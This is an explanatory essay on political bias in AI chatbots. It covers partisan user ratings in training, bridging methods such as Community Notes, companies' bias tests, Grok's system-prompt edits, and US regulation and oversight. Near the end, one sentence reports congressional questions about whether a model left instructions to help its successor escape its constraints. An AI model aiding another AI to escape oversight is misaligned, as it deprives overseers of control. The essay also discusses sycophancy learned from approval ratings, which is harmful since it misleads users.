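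Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off," but OpenAI trusted the metrics and released it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, later wrote that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

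A chatbot trained to win approval could cause a political problem that the joke example leaves out. Users rate answers to their own questions, and models already shift their answers when a user claims to be a conservative Republican. The easiest way to please everyone is therefore to give each user the answers their party likes. The average rating would be excellent, and neither Republicans nor Democrats would have a reason to report anything.

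The size of this effect depends on how heavily a company weights the ratings, which outsiders can't find out. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. It doesn't give the weights or say whether it treats ratings of political answers differently. Other leading laboratories don't appear to have published these details either, or the party mix of their raters. So there is good evidence that partisan ratings could tilt a chatbot, but no evidence that they have tilted a particular one.

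### Bridging as a remedy

A company could ask raters for their party and give each party equal weight. In the joke example, each joke would then win 40% of comparisons whatever the party mix of the raters, and the chatbot would refuse to tell either one. But raters may not want to reveal their party, or may lie about it.

*Bridging* avoids the question by counting a rating for more when people who usually disagree both give it. Community Notes is the largest system that works this way. *Birdwatch* (2022), by the team that built it, sets out the method, which predicts how helpful each person will find each note:

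predicted rating = μ + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and *i*_u is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh. The last term captures shared viewpoint by multiplying the rater's position *f*_u by the note's position *f*_n on the same scale, so it is positive when they are on the same side. The note's quality, *i*_n, is the remaining approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. X publishes a note if its quality is above a threshold, which was about 0.4 in the original version.

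Without being given anyone's party, the system estimates all the terms at once by fitting them to the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier for quality than for viewpoint, so approval that partisan loyalty could explain adds little to a note's quality score.

Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous, and raters on the left have a position of +1 and those on the right −1. Of the 100 people who rate two notes, 90 are on the left. (This ignores the penalty.)

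| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | Simple average | Viewpoint *f*_n | Quality *i*_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

A simple average would favor note A because most of the raters are on the left, but bridging publishes only note B. The same arithmetic would give each of the two jokes an underlying approval of 40%, even if 90% of the raters were Democrats, so the chatbot wouldn't learn the raters' double standard.

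Indicator reports that in a 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues, notes on X reduced the spread of the posts they were attached to by up to 62% and doubled the chance that the author deleted them. However, the notes usually arrived after most of the spread had already happened.

Bridging also doesn't produce equal numbers of corrections for each party. In the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, Republicans' posts received more approved notes than Democrats' posts did.

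The main drawback of bridging is that it leaves most notes unpublished. Fewer than one in ten proposed notes in that study won approval. Many of the others were surely poor or attracted too few ratings, but a good note can fail too. If 95% of the left and 15% of the right found an accurate note helpful, its quality in the example would be 0.25, and X would not publish it. The system is therefore weakest on the claims that divide people most. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since both sides can share a mistake.

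Silence is a bigger problem for a chatbot, which has to give some response. If no substantive answer appeals to both sides, bridging would reward a refusal or a vague reply. In a related result, Ali and colleagues found that training models only on answers whose raters fully agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, compared with 0.242 when they kept every rating. Full agreement among about three raters is a cruder test than bridging, but excluding disagreement also removes most of the information that raters provide.

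### Applying it to language models

So far, researchers have mostly proposed bridging for language models or tried it on narrow tasks. Li, De and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems could write notes while a diverse group of people decides which ones appear. Those decisions would train the AI to write notes that both sides find helpful. Three of the paper's contributors work on Community Notes. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and by January 2026 they were producing about 18% of approved notes, up from 11% in December, according to Indicator.

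However, there may be fewer human ratings to train on if users ask a chatbot instead of rating notes. Indicator also describes a study by Zhou and Hou, which found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after X added Grok than expected from the earlier trend.

Bridging also suits notes better than chatbots, because thousands of people can rate the same note. Chatbot conversations are private, and usually only one person rates each one, so there is no agreement to measure. To measure it, a company would need to show the same answers to a panel of people with different politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses a related approach, training models with DPO to prefer statements that can serve as a consensus.

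Other researchers combine the scores of different groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares training on the average of the groups' scores, the highest, the lowest, and a mixture that adapts as training proceeds. Its groups are countries, but the same rules would work for parties. In the joke example, Democrats' choices imply a score difference of +0.41 for the joke about the Republican, and Republicans' choices imply −1.39. If training used the lowest score, either party could block a joke, so the chatbot would refuse regardless of the mix of raters. With the highest score, it would tell a joke that either party favored.

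*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) replaces human raters with AI judges. On half of its 1,000 training prompts, a judge places each answer on a political scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A balanced answer earns 4 points, a mild lean in either direction earns 2, and a strong lean earns 1. On the other half, a judge scores helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the worst answers lose 4 points, which discourages the model from staying balanced by saying nothing useful. This keeps human raters' party affiliation out of the scores, but if the AI judge leans left, an answer it rates as balanced may lean left too.

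## How companies respond to complaints from each side

Executives can also change a chatbot deliberately, often because someone has complained. Complaints changed products fastest when they came from people with some power over the company, such as its owner or a senator. Many of these people were conservatives, but Republicans have run the federal government for most of the period for which good records exist, so it is hard to tell whether companies were responding to conservatives or to whoever held power.

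### The price of ignoring a complaint

A company can compare the cost of fixing a fault with the cost of doing nothing, which is roughly

cost of ignoring = *U* + *p*_C × *C* + *p*_L × *L*

Here *U* is the revenue from users who would leave. *C* is the value of the company's government contracts, and *p*_C is how much ignoring the complaint raises the chance of losing them. *L* is the cost of a lawsuit or investigation, and *p*_L is how much ignoring the complaint raises the chance of one.

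Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company holds a $200 million government contract and that repairing the fault behind its AI's false bribery claim about a senator would cost $3 million. Ignoring the senator's complaint would cost the company $1 million from angry users, whichever party the senator belongs to, and nobody is likely to sue. If the senator belongs to the governing party, ignoring the complaint also adds two percentage points to the chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $4 million. If the senator is in the opposition, it adds 0.1 points, or $0.2 million. The total expected cost is therefore $5 million for a governing-party senator and $1.2 million for an opposition senator, so the company repairs the fault only for the governing party. After a change of government it would favor the other party, even if nobody at the company preferred either one.

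The public's double standard affects *U*. If people leave mostly over harm to their own side, a chatbot with mainly Republican users loses more users by slandering a Republican than by slandering a Democrat.

Refusing a government's demands can hurt an AI company's business. In February 2026, Anthropic risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract unless it loosened its limits on military use of Claude (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, 2026). Anthropic refused. Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the administration labeled the company a "supply chain risk" (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026). The dispute was over surveillance and weapons, not over how Claude treats either political party.

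### Edits to Grok

xAI steers Grok largely through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before each conversation. Editing these is cheap and takes effect quickly, so the dated versions show what xAI changed after which complaint. For the analysis summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times.

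In June 2025, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly," a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the instructions of May 16, Grok had declined to say which side had been more violent since 2016. By July 6, xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and in the Times' test it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk also promised to fix Grok's answer about threats to Western civilization "by morning," according to New England Public Media (2025).

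xAI's July instruction allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims only if it could substantiate them, as Fortune notes, but Grok still praised Hitler two days later. xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. On July 11 it told Grok to "not blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media. It allowed politically incorrect answers again on July 15, about a week after the withdrawal and only four days after House members wrote to Musk about antisemitism.

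Some of xAI's edits to Grok limited Musk's influence. xAI reversed the February 2025 instruction that protected him and Trump after users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, users found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts when asked for its opinion. xAI then told it not to base answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (quoted in The Decoder). In both cases Grok had looked like its owner's mouthpiece, which is embarrassing for a company that advertises a truth-seeking chatbot.

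Musk controls xAI, so the edits he asked for are weak evidence about how companies weigh complaints from outsiders. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses is more informative. It runs without these editorial instructions, and it answered the same 41 questions much more neutrally, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini. Business customers presumably have less use for a politically slanted chatbot, and The Decoder concludes that xAI tailored the public version to its audience on X, where the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are mostly Republicans.

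### Meta, Google and Robby Starbuck

The activist Robby Starbuck complained to both Meta and Google that their chatbots had invented accusations against him, and he got very different results.

Meta was already presenting political bias as a problem to solve when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left" because of the training data available on the internet. Meta also said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions* reports that Meta described the new model's political lean as comparable to Grok's.

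Starbuck sued Meta that same month because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the Capitol. He had learned of the claim in August 2024 and first tried to resolve it without a lawsuit. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he became a consultant to Meta on political bias and invented claims as part of the settlement. The claim about the riot was a factual error that a chatbot could also make about someone with no known politics. By treating it partly as a problem of bias, Meta gave a conservative activist a say in how its models handle politics in general. The joint statement on the settlement mentions no left-wing counterpart.

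Starbuck says his complaints to Google accomplished little. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court ruling, sets out his allegations, which the judge assumed to be true only to decide whether the case could proceed. On December 13, 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawsuit lists 22 false outputs, including invented accusations of rape. All of them date from August to October 2025, after he sent two letters to Google's legal department.

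Senator Blackburn published her letter about Gemma on a Friday, and Google responded late that day by announcing that it was removing the model from AI Studio, its public testing site, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025).

Both targets were conservatives, so their politics can't explain the difference. Blackburn had just questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing, and Starbuck had no such power. That difference fits the incentive account, but the cases also differ in other ways. Taking a developers' model off a website is far easier than stopping a popular chatbot from ever inventing things about a particular person. Starbuck had also filed his lawsuit nine days before Blackburn's letter, so Google was already under pressure over the same kind of failure.

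The quick response also fixed little. Gemma remained available to developers through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and Google defended itself by saying it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. In a follow-up letter published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that withdrawing it from one site did nothing about those copies. She also noted that Gemini had not invented any crime when asked the same question about her. That is a fair reason to ask why Google released Gemma without similar safeguards, though one good answer from Gemini doesn't prove that Google can reliably prevent such fabrications.

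Starbuck's lawsuit may make complaints riskier to ignore. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company with a dated record of complaints about a chatbot's false claims will find it harder to plead ignorance. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she also declined to disregard Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built in bias against him. That theory rests on the output of Google's chatbot, which is poor evidence because his lawsuit is about the chatbot fabricating claims.

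### Boycotts and reputations

The largest organized complaint from the left has been about OpenAI's politics and contracts rather than ChatGPT's answers. Activists started the QuitGPT campaign after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump political fund. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 early pledges to cancel. The campaign grew sharply when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed.

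By early March 2026, QuitGPT's organizers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That figure includes people who only shared a message or signed up on the website, so it can't be used to estimate lost revenue. QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini among its alternatives and strongly advised against Grok. OpenAI's chief executive defended the agreement by saying it contained "technical safeguards." The campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT when reports emerged that OpenAI had filed to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. A company about to sell shares has more reason to worry about its reputation, but there is no good evidence that the boycott changed ChatGPT.

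Republicans and Democrats have also drifted apart in how they see some companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap was 12 points in the 2026 Axios Harris poll. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration a few months earlier. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies in the poll, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

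These gaps don't follow the models' political lean. Republicans and Democrats who judged unlabeled answers in 2025 saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, yet Republicans think better of the company than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation among Republicans therefore seems to depend more on other things, perhaps including Trump's enthusiasm for the industry. If so, making ChatGPT more neutral might do little to win over either party. Axios also notes that companies with smaller party gaps generally scored higher overall. This could give companies a reason to avoid taking sides, but it is only a correlation. A failure that mostly bothers one party will both lower a company's score and widen its gap.

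Grok had a much worse reputation in the United Kingdom than the industry average, according to YouGov. YouGov surveys adults there daily and subtracts negative answers from positive ones, on a scale from −100 to +100. Grok scored −22.4 for general impression, compared with an industry average of −1.2, and −20.7 for whether people would recommend it, compared with −2.2. These scores can't separate the effect of Grok's failures from that of its association with Musk, and YouGov gives no breakdown by party.

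None of these figures measures how much a single failure affects a company's income. To estimate *U*, researchers would need cancellation counts by party from before and after an incident, and only the companies have records similar to these.

### Swapping sides to test a model

Under pressure from politicians, companies have built tests to show that their models treat both sides alike. Anthropic's test closely resembles a target-swap test, but it measures the model's double standard instead of the public's.

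Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts, in which two requests share a topic, a task and nearly the same wording but take opposing political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under Obama, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair scores low on even-handedness. Two other measures track whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to answer.

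Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with requests ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories, and used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, despite Meta's claim to have cut refusals below 2%. Both refusal rates could be right, because the two companies used different prompts.

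OpenAI's test varies the user's politics in finer steps. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic framed five ways: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on OpenAI's five categories of bias. OpenAI reports scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Bias appeared mainly in answers to the charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones.

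OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in real use show signs of political bias. That figure understates the problem for anyone who asks about politics, because most people ask about other things. If 2% of answers concerned politics, those showing signs of bias would make up as much as 0.5% of the political answers.

Newer Anthropic models have kept their high scores. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 96% (Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026)). In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on a group of safety tests that includes bias, and it was still testing for political bias when it released Fable 5.1 in September (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)).

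These scores seem hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's June 2026 test, in which Claude often gave only left-leaning arguments. The table compares them. The last column is the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments minus the share with only right-leaning ones.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Left minus right in the Post's test, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
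| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 7 points (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43 points (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 77 points (GPT-5.5) |

Both tests put the companies in the same order, apart from the tie at the top. That would happen by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only mild evidence that the tests detect the same thing. The sizes differ because Anthropic mostly asked models to argue for an assigned side, while the Post asked them questions and let them choose a side. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue against it whenever someone asks whether it is right.

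### What the tests can miss

The companies wrote these tests, ran them and had their own models grade the answers. Anthropic responds that the choice of grader made little difference. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a smaller sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions so that outsiders could repeat the test.

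But models can give the same grades because they share a political lean. If both Claude and GPT-5 grade a progressive phrase as neutral, neither will mark it down. Claude and GPT-5 also disagreed about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Human graders from both parties would be a better check, and a company could use bridging to count only the verdicts that graders from both parties share.

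The comparison with competitors is also weakened because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Gemini came first anyway, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

Equal treatment can also become false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally well supported when the evidence favors one. After Meta's announcement about left-leaning bias, the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD found that Llama 4 suggested conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation, with a note that it was controversial (Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025)). In 2025, Grok began repeating climate skeptics' arguments, and its output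 included the explanation that xAI's push for neutrality "could amplify minority views," according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Neither case proves that an effort at balance caused the answer. GLAAD's finding includes no comparison with older versions, and a chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions is unreliable evidence.

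Anthropic's guidelines try to avoid the problem by requiring accuracy on every topic and multiple perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The scoring is more vulnerable because it rewards similarly strong evidence for both sides, so a model could lose points for honestly reporting that one side has little evidence.

Companies may also fix only what draws complaints. 404 Media criticized Meta for concentrating on left-leaning bias when researchers have documented discrimination based on race, gender and nationality far more thoroughly. People often can't tell that a model has discriminated against them, because they don't see how it would have treated someone else. Complaints are still useful, and a company can't investigate everything, but they reveal the failures that angry and well-connected people notice.

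The bias tests also miss false accusations, because they concentrate on arguments and opinions. A model could score 95% and still invent more crimes for one party's senators than for the other's. Companies could check by asking the same question about many politicians from each party and counting the false accusations. If a model made a false accusation in 1% of answers about one party and 2% about the other, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 2,300 answers per party, or more if the errors clustered around a few names. An automated test could easily collect that many, and the results would show whether conservatives are right that false accusations against them form a pattern.

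### Appeasement or correction

Critics see these changes as attempts to please whoever holds power. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported that companies were adjusting their policies to placate Republicans even before Trump's order against "woke AI," which ties federal contracts to neutrality. Gizmodo described Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as seeking favor with the administration in the hope of lighter regulation. Meta had ended its diversity programs and promoted a former Republican official, Joel Kaplan, to lead its global affairs. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized Claude's neutrality just as the administration stepped up its campaign.

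The companies can reply that their models do lean left. Both Democrats and Republicans noticed the lean in unlabeled answers, and Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an outside test from July 2025, placed every popular model left of center, including Grok. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024, when a Democrat was president, but it said this after the pressure had begun.

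Both accounts can be true, because a lean can exist for years and get attention only when people who dislike it take office. A company that is correcting a lean should stop at balance and fix errors that favor the right as readily as errors that favor the left, which is how to tell the two accounts apart. xAI fails this test, because Grok without its special instructions was already about as neutral as its competitors, and xAI pushed the public version further right. But xAI was following its owner's wishes more than the government's.

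The charge of appeasement fits Meta better than Anthropic. Meta announced a political correction, hired an adviser from one side, and then scored far below its competitors on even-handedness, although a competitor ran that test. Anthropic gave up a large contract rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. Publishing a neutrality score costs far less than losing that contract, however, so the refusal doesn't prove that political pressure had no effect on how Anthropic trains Claude. Any of these companies could make the charge easier to judge by publishing how many complaints it receives about harm to each party, how long it takes to respond, and what it changes.

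## How partisan complaints shape regulation and enforcement

Officials can cancel a contract, demand internal documents or change the law, which an angry user can't. Republicans have mostly used these powers to pursue slights against conservatives, while Democrats have concentrated on a company owned by a Republican donor. If officials chose cases by severity, an invented crime or a sexual image of a child would come before an unflattering opinion of a politician, whichever party it hurt. The two parties have cooperated much more on harms with no obvious political target.

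### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

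These principles apply equally to a model that favors the right, but all the order's examples would offend conservatives. They include the images of the Founding Fathers, an image model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements, and a chatbot that opposed "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Severity can't explain that choice of examples, because Grok had praised Hitler 15 days earlier and the order doesn't mention it. Around the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

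The budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a technical description of the model, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

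Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. The guidance also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its principles to them. Some of the Pentagon's uses of Grok may therefore fall outside the rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

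| Version | What the contractor must do | Treatment of ideology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Bans manipulation in favor of ideological dogma, naming diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example |
| June draft | Ensure that the model follows the principles | Bans the same manipulation without naming DEI |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers | Drops the ban on partisan judgments but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

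Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft of GSA's AI contract clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). GSA also capped the removal costs a vendor might owe at 25% of the affected order.

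The duty on companies is now milder, but officials can still test a model for any factor they choose and suspend its use at any time. A future Democratic administration could use the same clause against a model it considered too conservative. So far, no agency seems to have publicly ended a contract over political bias.

### Whether the government may insist on neutral tools

Defenders of the order can argue that the government, like any customer, is entitled to choose what it buys. The order states that it is not meant to regulate what companies sell to the public, and it is based on the government's duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A benefits office that uses a chatbot to explain the law has good reason to reject one that promotes either party. The worry about slant is also reasonable, since both Democrats and Republicans noticed a left lean in unlabeled answers.

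In a July 2025 letter to AI companies, Senator Markey's office called the order "patently unconstitutional." Markey argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to pressure companies into adopting political viewpoints.

In a 2013 case about groups that received federal money to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court said the government may define what it is paying for but may not use the payment to control what the recipient says elsewhere. A rule about the chatbot inside a benefits office is probably allowed, but a rule that changes how a company trains the model it sells to everyone is more doubtful. The order could have that effect because it covers how developers build a model, not only how the government's copy behaves.

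Companies can limit the effect by giving the government's version separate instructions, as xAI already does for business customers. The objection therefore seems weaker against the final GSA clause, which mainly requires accuracy, than against an order that singles out DEI. It is harder to believe that a government wants neutrality when it names one side's ideas as the example of bias.

### Inquiries from each party

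In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor inputs, and an explanation of why their models ranked Trump low. He relied on a state law against deceiving consumers, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral.

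A ranking like this is an opinion, and each side had facts to cite. Bailey pointed to Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. The chatbots had cited the white nationalist Nick Fuentes and Trump's use of the antisemitic slur "shylock," according to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. Grok praised Hitler the same month, but Bailey did not send xAI a letter. The same legal theory could have applied to Grok, because Musk had marketed it as truth-seeking. Bailey seems to have cared more about an insult to Trump than about antisemitism in chatbots.

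Kazaryan and Haek argue that Bailey's letters to the chatbot makers were an attempt at *jawboning*, or informally pressuring companies to suppress speech. They point out that Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for doing this to social media companies. Bailey's name was at the top of the 2023 complaint. He has since left office, and no lawsuit or settlement appears to have resulted from the letters.

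House Republicans objected to pressure from the other direction. On March 13, 2025, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating AI content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls these requests subpoenas, but the committee's own list, *Letters*, records them as letters.

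Jordan wrote to the 16 companies that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety. xAI had not signed, so its omission has an innocent explanation, even though it looks like favoritism.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls Jordan's and Bailey's complaints logically opposite. Jordan suspected officials had made companies restrict their models too much, while Bailey thought the companies hadn't restricted them enough when the subject was Trump. No single free-speech principle supports both complaints, but both would help Republicans.

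The committee's list shows no further letters about the Biden administration and AI through July 22, 2026. Jordan turned to foreign governments instead. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, this time including xAI, that existing subpoenas covered their dealings with foreign censors, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

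Democrats have repeatedly questioned xAI's work for the Pentagon. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about the contract, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and xAI's access to sensitive data (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok*, 2025). In a February 2026 letter, senators objected to plans to run Grok inside the Pentagon's network and also cited Grok's sexual deepfakes of children (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). A month later, Warren asked for the agreement, all related communications and details of the safeguards by March 30 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have made the agreement public.

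Severity explains much, but not all, of this persistence. Praise for Hitler and sexual images of children are severe failures, and neither mainly hurts Democrats. But Warren also suggested that Musk was improperly profiting from his time in government, which is a complaint about him rather than the AI's behavior. And no Democrat seems to have pursued Google nearly as hard over Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn.

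House Democrats have also investigated a failure that hurts neither party. In August 2026 they sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. The minority party's tools include inviting its own witnesses, proposing subpoenas and requesting investigations by Congress's audit office (Rapallo, 2026). The majority can vote down a proposed subpoena, so the Democrats have depended largely on voluntary answers.

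### What the parties pursue together

The Take It Down Act, which passed the House 409 to 2, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that requirement. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companion apps. Attorneys general from both parties later wrote to xAI about Grok undressing people in images, so Musk's politics did not protect his company from complaints about this kind of harm.

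The victims of these failures are mostly private people, and many are children. People can recognize the harm without settling a political question, and taking an image down doesn't give either party an advantage. Voters of both parties can imagine the same thing happening to their own families. A made-up bribery allegation is nearly as easy to check, but its victim is a politician whom half the country opposes.

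The parties also cooperate on some less personal risks, which likewise have no partisan target. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models.

Officials can still enforce a shared rule selectively. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the Take It Down Act for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. A regulator that acted quickly on fake images of its allies and slowly on those of its opponents would bring the double standard back, even though the law protects everyone equally.

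### Whether rival watchdogs add up to full oversight

Oversight might work even if each party's officials are biased, because each side may catch what the other excuses. James Madison made a similar argument in 1788, when he wrote that ambition must counteract ambition. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) defends a related form of congressional oversight, in which legislators wait for aggrieved groups to complain, and argues that this often works better than routine inspection.

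Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party's watchdog pursues 80% of the AI failures that hurt its own side, 10% of those that hurt the other side and 20% of those with no partisan target. If both watchdogs have power and choose their cases independently, on average both will pass over 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the failures that hurt one side, and at least one will pursue the other 82%. Both will pass over 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the failures with no partisan target, leaving 36% that at least one pursues.

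| Whom the failure hurts | Pursued if both parties have power | Pursued if only Democrats have power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 82% | 80% |
| Republicans | 82% | 10% |
| Neither party | 36% | 20% |

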